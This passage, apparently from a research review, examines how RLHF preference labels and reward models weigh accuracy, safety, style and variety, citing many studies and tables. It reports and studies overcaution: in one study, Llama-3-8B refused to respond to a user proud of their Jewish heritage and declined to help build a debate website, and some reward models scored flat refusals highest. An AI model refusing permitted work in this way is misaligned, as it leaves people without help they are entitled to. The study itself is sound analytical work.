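These scores measure the weight given to accuracy only indirectly. A reward model that hasn't learned the limit for paracetamol can't penalise an answer that gives it as 6 grams, however heavily the model weights accuracy. The bad answers are also more obvious in some parts than in others. And because LLM judges supplied the answer key for factuality, an error that both judges missed would count as correct.

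Malik and colleagues trained the same base models on different preference data. They found that a dataset from Skywork was particularly helpful for safety and focus, while the Tulu 3 data were better for factuality. Combining them gave the best average score for every base model. So the choice of preference data affects how well a reward model recognises errors. The researchers also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question. A reward model's score on the factuality part was the best predictor of how well its chosen answers did on other tests.

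### When accuracy loses

Preference training doesn't generally make models less accurate. Malik and colleagues report that Tulu 3 8B averaged 54.1 across nine tests before preference training and 60.3 after DPO, and their best RLHF model scored higher still. The average covers several skills, so it doesn't isolate factual knowledge, but it would be unlikely to rise this much if preference training consistently made answers more appealing at the expense of accuracy.

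Accuracy is most at risk when an error takes effort to find. George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1948, but an answer that says he wrote it in 1949 looks right even to a rater who checks it against a source that gives 1949 as the publication date. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*. They had people check answers to search queries sentence by sentence, using the web and reference works. Checking every pair this way would be too expensive for most preference datasets. A confident tone makes matters worse by removing a cue that might have prompted the rater to check.

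The rarity of errors is a separate problem that careful labels don't solve. When most sentences are true, a model can do well by approving nearly everything. In the data from Ma and colleagues, 86.9% of the answers were correct. The researchers trained models to find the incorrect sentences and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines how many errors a model catches with how many of the sentences it flags are actually wrong. A model trained on a single correctness score for each answer scored 0.26. The best version, which compared each sentence with source documents and reasoned about the result, reached 0.34. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts made the models worse at finding errors, and the researchers had to add a reward for catching them.

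An average can also hide rare errors. In the marketplace experiment, a third of the products had the wanted feature, a third lacked it and a third had no information about it. RLHF cut the share of claims that matched the assistant's table from 71% to 44%. If 90% of the products had had the feature and the rest had been split evenly between the other two groups, the same behaviour in each group would have raised that share from 85% to 90%, because the trained model is better at confirming features that exist. A developer watching only the average would see an improvement, while most buyers of products without the feature would be told that the products had it.

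Preference labels reward accuracy much more reliably when raters have the time and knowledge to check answers, when the answer key is unambiguous, or when errors are common enough to decide many comparisons. A wrong paracetamol dose meets none of these conditions. A rater has to leave the page to check it, the answer sounds expert, and most other medical answers in the batch are probably right.

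## Is safety underweighted?

A model can be safe by refusing a harmful request, such as how to poison a neighbour's dog, or by giving advice that does no harm, such as the right limit for paracetamol. People's preferences differ in these two cases, partly because different people bear the harm. A wrong dose would hurt the person asking about paracetamol, so they want the safe answer and only have to recognise it. The person asking about the dog wants an answer that would hurt someone else, so a refusal frustrates them.

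Preference labels can therefore underweight harmless advice because raters miss a danger, and underweight refusals even when raters see the danger clearly.

### How people react to refusals

People tend to dislike refusals, whatever their reason for asking. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants neutral-sounding requests, each with a motive to imagine. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might imagine compiling a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. Participants then rated a reply, which could be anything from a flat refusal to a full answer. They preferred full answers whether the motive was innocent or malicious, and reacted more negatively to refusals when it was malicious.

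Among replies that withheld something, participants disliked partial compliance the least. Partially compliant replies gave general information without actionable details, and they lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as deliberately vague, with no statement that the model is withholding anything. Participants may have disliked it less partly because they didn't notice the refusal, and a developer who values honesty might not want to reward that.

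Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for the same dislike of refusals in logs of real conversations. Because models choose their words partly at random, a model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal clearly reduced the chance of another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Another message is an ambiguous sign, though, since some users stay only to retry the request and others leave because they have what they need.

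Votes are closer to preference labels, and they suggest that users strongly dislike ethical refusals. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Answers had a win rate of 8% when the model refused on ethical grounds, compared with 36% when it did not, although Pasch did not adjust for differences between the requests.

People may even prefer a made-up answer (a hallucination) to an honest refusal. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals. Explaining occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction was still slightly lower than among people who saw no refusals.

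A developer who trained only on these reactions would probably teach the model to answer more harmful requests. The labels underweight safety if the goal is to avoid harm, since they don't include the reactions of people the answers might hurt, but not if the goal is to satisfy users.

### Who rates, and with what instructions

Some raters favour refusals and others penalise them. LMArena voters penalised refusals, as Movva and colleagues found, while HH-RLHF's raters penalised compliance with violent or illegal requests. LMArena voters write their own requests and usually want an answer, whereas HH-RLHF's raters were judging answers for Anthropic. The requests also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the raters' instructions.

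Raters can reward safe help when asked to consider both safety and helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared two OpenAI models that differed only in their safety training. One had learned when to refuse, while the other had learned to help as much as it safely could, which OpenAI calls safe completion. Raters compared the models' answers to real requests related to illicit behaviour and were told to look for the right balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. They preferred the safe-completion model much more often.

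The reviewers also judged that model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. Because the same model did better on both measures, the result doesn't show how much helpfulness the reviewers would have given up for safety. Measuring that would require pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the more dangerous one.

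Changing the instructions has less effect on LLM judges. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges definitions of safety that departed from the usual ones, for example by allowing sexual content. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. They were better at using new facts, such as explanations of recent slang and events, which improved their verdicts. A developer who replaces human raters with a judge may therefore get labels that reflect the definition of safety the judge learned in training, even after writing a different policy into the prompt.

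### What clinicians prefer

Medical answers are a good test of whether raters reward harmless advice, particularly when the raters are experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between pairs of answers, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. Thirteen language models wrote the answers, which covered 76 specialties, and the clinicians didn't know which model had written which. Besides picking the better answer, they rated answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful problem.

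Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Much of their evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons for which they had ratings of both answers. The clinician rated the chosen answer less harmless than the rejected one in 4.0% of them, and no more harmless in 46.0%. For accuracy, the figures were 2.1% and 39.0%. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria.

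The 46.0% is less alarming than it sounds because it is mostly ties. Subtracting the 4.0% leaves 42.0% of comparisons in which the clinician gave both answers the same harmlessness rating, so the choice had to depend on something else. The table separates the ties and shows how often clinicians chose the higher-rated answer when the ratings differed.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Same rating | Chosen answer rated lower | Chose the higher-rated answer, excluding ties |
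|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they gave safety little weight. But the figure probably overstates that weight, because the safer answer was often better in other ways too. As in HelpSteer2, the same person also judged harmlessness and chose the preferred answer, so a danger they didn't notice affected neither judgement.

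Some of the ties could be pairs in which both answers were dangerous, although the study doesn't report how many. Training on such a pair would make a dangerous answer more likely.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features best predicted the clinicians' choices. They used a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features predict no better than guessing and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. What they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588, and the safety features (accuracy and harmlessness) scored 0.551. They interpret this as a sign that clinicians reward presentation slightly more than safety.

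"Surface" is a doubtful name for this group, because clinicians also rated clarity and completeness. Leaving the warning signs of a heart attack out of an answer about chest pain makes it both incomplete and unsafe. Each group of features also predicts most of what the other does. A model with all the features reached a pseudo-R² of only 0.731, about 0.14 more than the surface features alone (0.588) and 0.18 more than the safety features alone (0.551). The small difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of which qualities the clinicians cared about.

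The study also compares whole models, but this evidence is weaker. It reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the share of answers with a harmlessness problem, but doesn't make clear whether preference means a model's score or its rank. A negative correlation with scores would mean that preferred models were safer, the opposite of the paper's conclusion, while a negative correlation with ranks, where 1 is the best, would mean that they were less safe. The figures printed for 12 of the models match neither version. They show almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.06 using scores and 0.11 using ranks.

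The failure rates are also hard to reconcile. None of those 12 models had a harmlessness problem in more than 18.0% of its ratings, yet the paper's overall rates are 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones. A model missing from the list could explain the difference only if it supplied many of the answers and failed very often.

Even if the figures were reliable, a model that clinicians prefer could fail often because it faced harder cases. Clinicians found a problem with accuracy or harmlessness in 38.2% of answers about pathology, but in 0.5% of those about endocrinology. Suppose one model answers only pathology questions and beats its rivals 70% of the time, while another answers only endocrinology questions and wins half the time. The first would rank higher and fail far more often, even if clinicians always chose the safer answer in each pair. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that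 the models faced different cases and warn against using their results as a safety ranking.

The top-ranked model can still have serious problems. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest preference score, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or below, compared with 7.2% for the second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer choosing a model for a hospital would need those rates, and win rates don't provide them. But the study gives little reason to think that clinicians ignore the dangers they notice.

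### Can one score preserve a shared concern for safety?

Developers usually train a single reward model on labels from many people, which could dilute a concern for safety that those people all share. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) shows that this need not happen. In the paper's setting, users judge sequences of actions. A user's reward for each action combines a part that reflects personal taste with a penalty for unsafe actions, K, which is the same for all users.

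Let L be the number of actions in a sequence, and m the largest amount by which taste can raise or lower the reward for one action. Taste can then make one sequence better than another by at most 2 × L × m. With ten actions and taste worth between −1 and +1 per action, this limit is 20. If K is above the limit, every user prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that, in this case, a single reward model trained on unlimited labels will score all safe sequences above all unsafe ones, however much users disagree about everything else.

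The reward model also learns the majority's tastes. If one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the reward model ranks every sequence as that group would. Lin and Brown tested this in simulated control tasks with computer-generated labels. In one task, all users wanted a robot to stay out of certain areas, but the majority wanted it to stand still and the minority, who supplied a tenth as much data, wanted it to move quickly. The reward model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as predicted, but also gave too much reward to behaviour the majority liked.

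They also tried a toy language task with one question, three types of answer, and two users who supplied 80% and 20% of the labels. The shared safety standard helped only when it had enough influence. When they combined the learned reward with a reward for a new task, giving the learned reward a quarter of the weight barely reduced harmful choices. Giving it three quarters made the model worse at the task, because the learned reward included the majority's tastes as well as the safety standard.

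These results show that merging people's preferences into one score doesn't by itself erase safety. But they depend on everyone agreeing about what is unsafe, and on a penalty large enough to outweigh any difference in taste. LMArena's votes against refusals suggest that the public doesn't agree about which requests are harmful enough to refuse. People may agree about what is unsafe in medical advice, but a rater who doesn't notice a wrong dose won't penalise it. Labelling errors can also hurt safety in particular. When Lin and Brown flipped labels at random to test their own alternative method, it became less safe while its task performance hardly changed.

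### Rare and severe failures

Lin and Brown's proof assumes unlimited labels, so it doesn't cover dangers that rarely appear in the data. Preference labels already tend to favour frequent small improvements over rare large ones, and tests based on win rates have the same weakness.

Suppose a new version of a medical assistant is clearer than the old one and wins 55% of ordinary comparisons. But it gives a dangerous dose on one question in 1,000, and the rater always notices and chooses the old version. The new version's overall win rate is still 54.9%. In a test of 3,000 comparisons, the developer would expect about three dangerous answers, with a 5% chance of seeing none. Luck typically changes the number of wins by about 27 in either direction, so three losses would be too few to notice in the total.

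The harm can easily outweigh the benefit. If the added clarity is worth 0.1 units per question on average, and about 1 in 1,000 answers gives a dangerous dose that does 1,000 units of harm, the new version does about 1 unit of harm per question, ten times the benefit. Over a million questions, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers while winning most of its comparisons. Hiring better raters would not help, because the raters in this example make no mistakes.

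Testing risky topics separately would help. If questions about children's doses make up 1% of all questions and account for all the dangerous answers, the new version fails on 10% of those questions, so a test of 100 of them should reveal about ten failures. But the developer has to suspect the right topic first, and then decide how much those failures should count against the gain in clarity.

Recording the severity of each failure also helps. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Another model graded 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A count of unsafe answers would miss this difference. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that safety training alone was responsible.

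### Refusing harmless requests

Safety can also get too much weight, or the wrong kind, so that a model refuses harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured such refusals in 21 models whose parameters are public. When one user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B refused to respond in case its reply seemed discriminatory. It also declined to help someone create a website for debating controversial topics.

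The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless requests written to look suspicious. Models would probably refuse fewer requests in ordinary use.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
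| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two failure rates had a correlation of only −0.032, so how often a model refused harmless requests gave almost no indication of how it would handle harmful ones. But a study of 32 systems by Cui and colleagues, cited in *Blind Refusal* (2026), found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and excessive refusal.

The choice of models may explain the disagreement. If models are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, a more cautious model will refuse more of both, which would produce a strong correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas included models with very different abilities. Airavata often failed in both ways, while Qwen rarely failed in either, and including such models can hide a trade-off among the rest. Neither correlation shows what would happen if a developer gave safety more weight when training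 a particular model.

Preference data can cause excessive refusal if the examples are too narrow. Suppose a dataset mentions poison only in requests from would-be poisoners, and raters always prefer the refusal. The labels are correct, but they don't show whether the model should refuse only would-be poisoners or anyone who mentions poison. A reward model that learned the broader rule would fit the data perfectly, but it would also favour refusing a parent who asks which garden plants are poisonous. Adding harmless questions like this one would let raters mark the difference by preferring helpful answers.

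Reward models can also favour refusals that users dislike. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the different types of reply. Among the replies that held something back, they often scored partial compliance lowest, although people minded it least. When the prompt included a malicious motive, several of them gave their highest scores to a flat refusal. Training on those scores could teach a model to refuse outright when it could have given safe, limited help.

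OpenAI's safe-completion method is meant to avoid this by scoring what an answer contains instead of whether the model refused. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same details about igniting pyrotechnic material, one worded more suspiciously than the other. The older model, o3, gave full instructions for one and refused the other. The new method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, but a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get one.

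In the controlled comparison, the new method made answers slightly more helpful on harmless and ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, helpfulness among the safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer, but its answers to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour were slightly less safe than the old method's.

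## Does style get too much weight?

Style covers several qualities, and preference training affects them differently, though people usually blame style as a whole when preference labels underweight accuracy or safety. Raters tend to reward length and formatting over concision. Their labels don't record variety across a model's answers at all.

### Which parts of style raters reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how far raters favour 40 traits in three preference datasets. For each pair of answers, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) picked the answer with more of a trait, such as politeness, or reported that the trait did not separate them. The researchers compared these picks with the raters' choices, using a measure they call strength:

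strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer has more of the trait than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and here it equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. It is 1 if raters always chose the answer with more of the trait, 0 if they did so half the time, and −1 if they never did.

| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
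| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More confident | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More factually correct | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |

Raters favored longer answers and answers with more formatting in all three datasets. They also favored polite answers in MultiPref and PRISM, but politeness made almost no difference to LMArena voters. Raters slightly favored confident answers in all three datasets, perhaps partly because such answers seem more accurate. Crowdworkers in an earlier study found the fewest errors in the most assertive answers.

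A trait's strength depends heavily on how often it varies between answers. In MultiPref, one answer was more verbose in 96% of pairs, and raters chose it about two-thirds of the time. The answers differed in factual correctness in only 14% of pairs, but in those pairs raters chose the more correct one about three-quarters of the time. Correctness therefore predicted raters' choices better when it varied, but the strength of verbosity was nearly five times that of correctness. A developer who trains on these labels gets many examples favouring length for each one favouring accuracy.

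The figures for correctness are not very reliable, though. The language model agreed with Findeis and colleagues' own judgements of which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also tended to pick the same answer as more correct, better formatted, longer and more confident, so some of the apparent preference for accuracy may be a preference for style.

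In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Experts preferred verbosity only slightly less than non-experts did, and replacing the experts with GPT-4 Turbo would have strengthened the preference.

A model can also end up with an extreme version of the traits voters like. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. It was wordier than the version Meta released to the public in nearly every pair of responses, with a strength of 0.97 for verbosity and 0.96 for bold and italic text. The comparison doesn't show how Meta trained it.

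### Style against correctness

Preferring longer answers isn't a mistake if the longer answers are better. To find out whether style outweighs substance, researchers need pairs in which the two conflict. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, supplies them. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the test has about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect answers. Both sets come in the same three styles: short text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting.

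Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the same style in the three Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the three Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three sets, and one that chose at random would score 50%.

The first five rows below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The last two come from *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove the bias from a reward model. The last two columns convert the accuracies into Bradley–Terry score differences. The correctness figure comes from the Normal comparisons, and the style figure is half the gap between Easy and Hard.

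| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, extra data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.44 | 0.52 |
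| Gemma 2 9B, before debiasing | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after debiasing | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The conversion is rough because it treats accuracy over many prompts as a win rate on one pair, but it shows why a Hard score can fall below 50%. In the two older models at the top, style counts for slightly more than correctness, so when the two conflict, the model usually ranks the wrong answer higher. Some of this may not be style bias, since a language model wrote the short versions and may have cut useful content.

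The bias toward longer answers probably starts in the labels and grows in training. Singhal and colleagues, as cited by Wang and colleagues, found that the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

### What better data can fix

Careful labelling has greatly reduced the problem in the best newer reward models. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking. Human annotators had to verify facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Language models then labelled the rest of the data, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the kept pairs scored 86.5% on Hard. An experimental version reached 93.5% after the researchers added discarded pairs with the winner and loser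 swapped.

The checking mattered more than the amount of data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to an early version barely improved it. In a separate test, a round of ordinary human labelling raised the average score across several benchmarks by 0.4 points, and the full procedure with outside tools raised it by 3.2.

All of these models learned from win-or-lose labels through the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so that kind of label did not prevent the improvement. The 8B model's style figure is a third lower than that of the older Skywork model in the first row, and its correctness figure is three times as high. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from getting better at recognising correct answers rather than from ignoring style. That would also explain why the smallest model scored only 54.8% on Hard after training on the same data, since a model that can't spot errors has little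 except style to judge by.

A high RM-Bench score doesn't rule out other biases. Wang and colleagues cite Fein and colleagues (2026), who found that five reward models, some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, had persistent biases, including towards length and sycophancy. Newer tests cover more kinds of style. JudgeBiasBench, which *BiasReducer* (2026) uses, has separate sets of pairs for length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness.

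### Removing the bias by reweighting

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without collecting new labels. They trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. For these estimates, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If copies with a lower loss on a particular pair also tended to have a lower loss on the Hard comparisons, more weight on that pair should help with Hard. They raised the weights of pairs that would improve Hard at the expense of Easy, lowered the weights of those that would do the opposite, and retrained the model. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those.

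Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, which left the overall score almost unchanged. The original model earned some of its Easy points by following style, so losing them isn't necessarily bad. But the new model was no better at recognising correct answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that earlier methods also raised Hard scores and lowered Easy ones.

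Reweighting nearly removed the effect of style on chat prompts, where the model then scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. On coding prompts, the Hard score barely moved from 29%.

The method also cut accuracy on the Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety prompts that deserve a helpful answer. The wrong response the model preferred was typically a short refusal. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. Reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs because they seemed to favour length, but they also taught the model to help. Restoring their original weight reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without lowering the Hard score.

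The reweighting targeted RM-Bench, which was also its main test, so the gain on Hard probably overstates how well it would work on new data. On RewardBench 2, the new model scored 1.4 points lower than the original.

### LLM judges and the five criteria

LLM judges can have the same bias. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had judges compare various models' answers with those of a baseline model, both overall and on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.999 with their style scores, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with concision.

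It would be easy to conclude that the judges cared about style far more than safety, but most of the models had nearly identical safety scores. The correlation between two sets of scores x and y is:

r = Cov(x, y) / (σₓ × σᵧ)

If every model has the same safety score, the covariance and σₓ are both zero, and the correlation is undefined.

If safety scores vary only a little, one unusual model can determine their correlation with overall scores. Suppose four models all score 50 for safety and have overall scores of 20, 30, 40 and 50, while a fifth scores 40 for safety and 5 overall. The correlation is 0.77, although safety can't explain any of the differences among the first four. Neither a high nor a low correlation would show how much weight the judges gave to safety.

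The near-perfect figure for style has a different problem. Each judge gave its criterion scores and overall verdict together, so the style score may partly reflect a general impression of the answer. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses judges that assess one criterion at a time to avoid it. A newer test, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), looked for the halo effect in essay marking. It found no credible sign that LLM judges were more prone to it than trained people using the same marking scales, though it describes the question as still open.

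Feuer and colleagues also edited the best-scoring model's answers, which is stronger evidence. Compressing the answers as far as possible cut the model's score by 63%, and a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model that may have missed many of the false facts, so the experiment doesn't show that it gave little weight to errors it detected. Either way, training on such judgments would penalize these factual errors less than sarcasm or extreme brevity.

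### When style deserves its weight

A preference for style isn't an error in itself. A correct timetable of paracetamol doses may be easier to follow than a paragraph giving the same doses. These studies measured which answers people or models preferred, not whether readers understood them, so they don't establish how much weight formatting deserves.

Style-controlled rankings try to separate style from the rest of an answer's appeal. LMArena introduced controls for Markdown formatting and later for sentiment, as Findeis and colleagues note. The usual method takes the regression of choices on differences between answers and adds the strengths of the two models, s_A and s_B:

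P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …)

Each d is now a difference in style, such as length or number of headings. Ranking the models by s then predicts which would win if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose one model beats another 65% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.62, and the regression attributes 0.40 of that to longer answers. Controlling for length leaves a difference of 0.22, or a win rate of about 55%. This method assumes that length and formatting matter only as style. If half of the benefit of length came from useful detail, the fair win rate would be 60%.

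The simplest form of style control also assumes that a style feature has the same effect on every prompt. A table may help someone compare phones but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. Features that nobody measures, such as charm, still affect the model's estimated strength. The controlled ranking still relies on votes, so it doesn't correct for errors that voters miss.

### Concision

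In MultiPref, the more concise answer won only about 28% of the pairs in which the two answers differed in concision. Some of those answers probably lost because they left out something useful. But comparing answers side by side may also put concise ones at a disadvantage, because the rater can see in the longer answer what the shorter one omits, while a user who receives only the shorter answer may not feel that anything is missing.

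Developers can overcome the preference for long answers during post-training. Findeis and colleagues compared newer models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat scored 0.79 for concision and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.27, where a positive score means more concise than GPT-4o. A second language model, from Anthropic, also judged GPT-5.1 Chat much more concise than GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro less concise.

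### Variety

Variety is harder to protect, because training can reduce it even when raters only slightly prefer one kind of answer. Suppose the base policy writes ten different poems about autumn equally often, and one of them scores 1 point higher than the rest. By the formula for the best policy, that poem's share rises from 10% to 23% when the penalty β is 1, and to 94% when β is 0.2. At the lower penalty, the model rarely writes the other nine, even though they may be almost as good.

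Repeated rounds of training can make this worse. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied methods in which a model writes new answers, a reward signal picks the winners, and the model trains on them before writing the next batch. With each round, the mix of qualities favoured in the model's answers moved further from the mix in the original human data. To counter this, the researchers instruct the model to aim for different qualities on different prompts, in the same proportions as in that data.

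Training models to imitate example answers can also reduce variety, even without preference labels. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured the variety of meaning in answers from models trained this way. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and adding more examples reduced variety further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety during this imitation stage and others during DPO. It also reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task.

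Measured variety also depends on whether researchers count low-quality answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a finding by Shypula and colleagues that preference-tuned models keep more variety than others when only high-quality answers count. If a base model writes a thousand different poems about autumn but only five are good, a trained model that reliably writes twenty good ones gives the reader more choice.

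## Does recording how much better an answer is help?

Careful fact-checking has made the best reward models much better at recognising correct answers, even though their labels still record only which answer won. A developer can also make the label record how much better the winner is. Raters can express this as a sum of money, a grade such as "slightly better", or a separate mark for each answer.

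### Putting a price on the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum used a method that experimental economists have long used to measure how much people value things. Raters compared two answers and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For part of the data, the researchers instead set the value of one reference improvement at 1 and asked raters to value other improvements relative to it.

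Training then uses the squared loss given earlier to fit the difference between the two answers' scores to the stated amount, w. The rest of RLHF stays the same. A matching version of DPO, which Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal DPO or CDPO, replaces each score with the reward that the policy implies:

loss = (β · log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − β · log(π(worse) / π₀(worse)) − w)²

No method can guarantee finding the best model from ordinal labels alone, but Whitfill and Slocum prove that RLHF with the squared loss always finds it under certain assumptions. The developer's preferences between models must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, which justify adding up scores across answers and prompts. An extra dollar must be worth the same to the rater however much they have already spent. The dollar amounts must also be accurate and cover every pair of answers to every prompt. Nobody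 can collect that many labels, so the reward model still has to generalise from a small sample.

Some raters tend to set higher prices than others, so the researchers divide each rater's prices by the standard deviation of that rater's prices. This works if all the raters see a similar mix of prompts. Suppose one rater prices only medical errors, at $50 to $150, and another prices only changes of wording, at 10 to 30 cents. After the division, the medical errors and the wording changes would look equally important, which would erase the difference the method is meant to record.

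The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements of answers from LMArena and HH-RLHF. Of the five raters, some were undergraduates and others were freelancers with labelling experience. They reported anecdotally that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer. In one example, a rater valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 more than one that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another, a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13 more than the alternative.

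The dataset contains fewer very large amounts than the Bradley–Terry model implies. Whitfill and Slocum treat this as evidence against the model, but it also casts doubt on their motivating example, in which a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as other improvements. Such extreme differences may be rare in ordinary chat data, or raters may be reluctant to name very large sums.

### Three experiments with prices

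The first experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts. Raters judged and priced the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training could change only how often the final model answered like each of the two. In this setting, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO favours the one with the larger total amount.

CDPO favoured the rater's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods made the same choice in 353 cases, so counting wins was usually good enough. In the other 48, the percentages imply that raters had a clear favourite 36 times, and that CDPO picked it in 32 of those. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information the wins don't. It may overstate the benefit, though, because the same people gave both the amounts and the overall verdicts, and may have tried to be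 consistent. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

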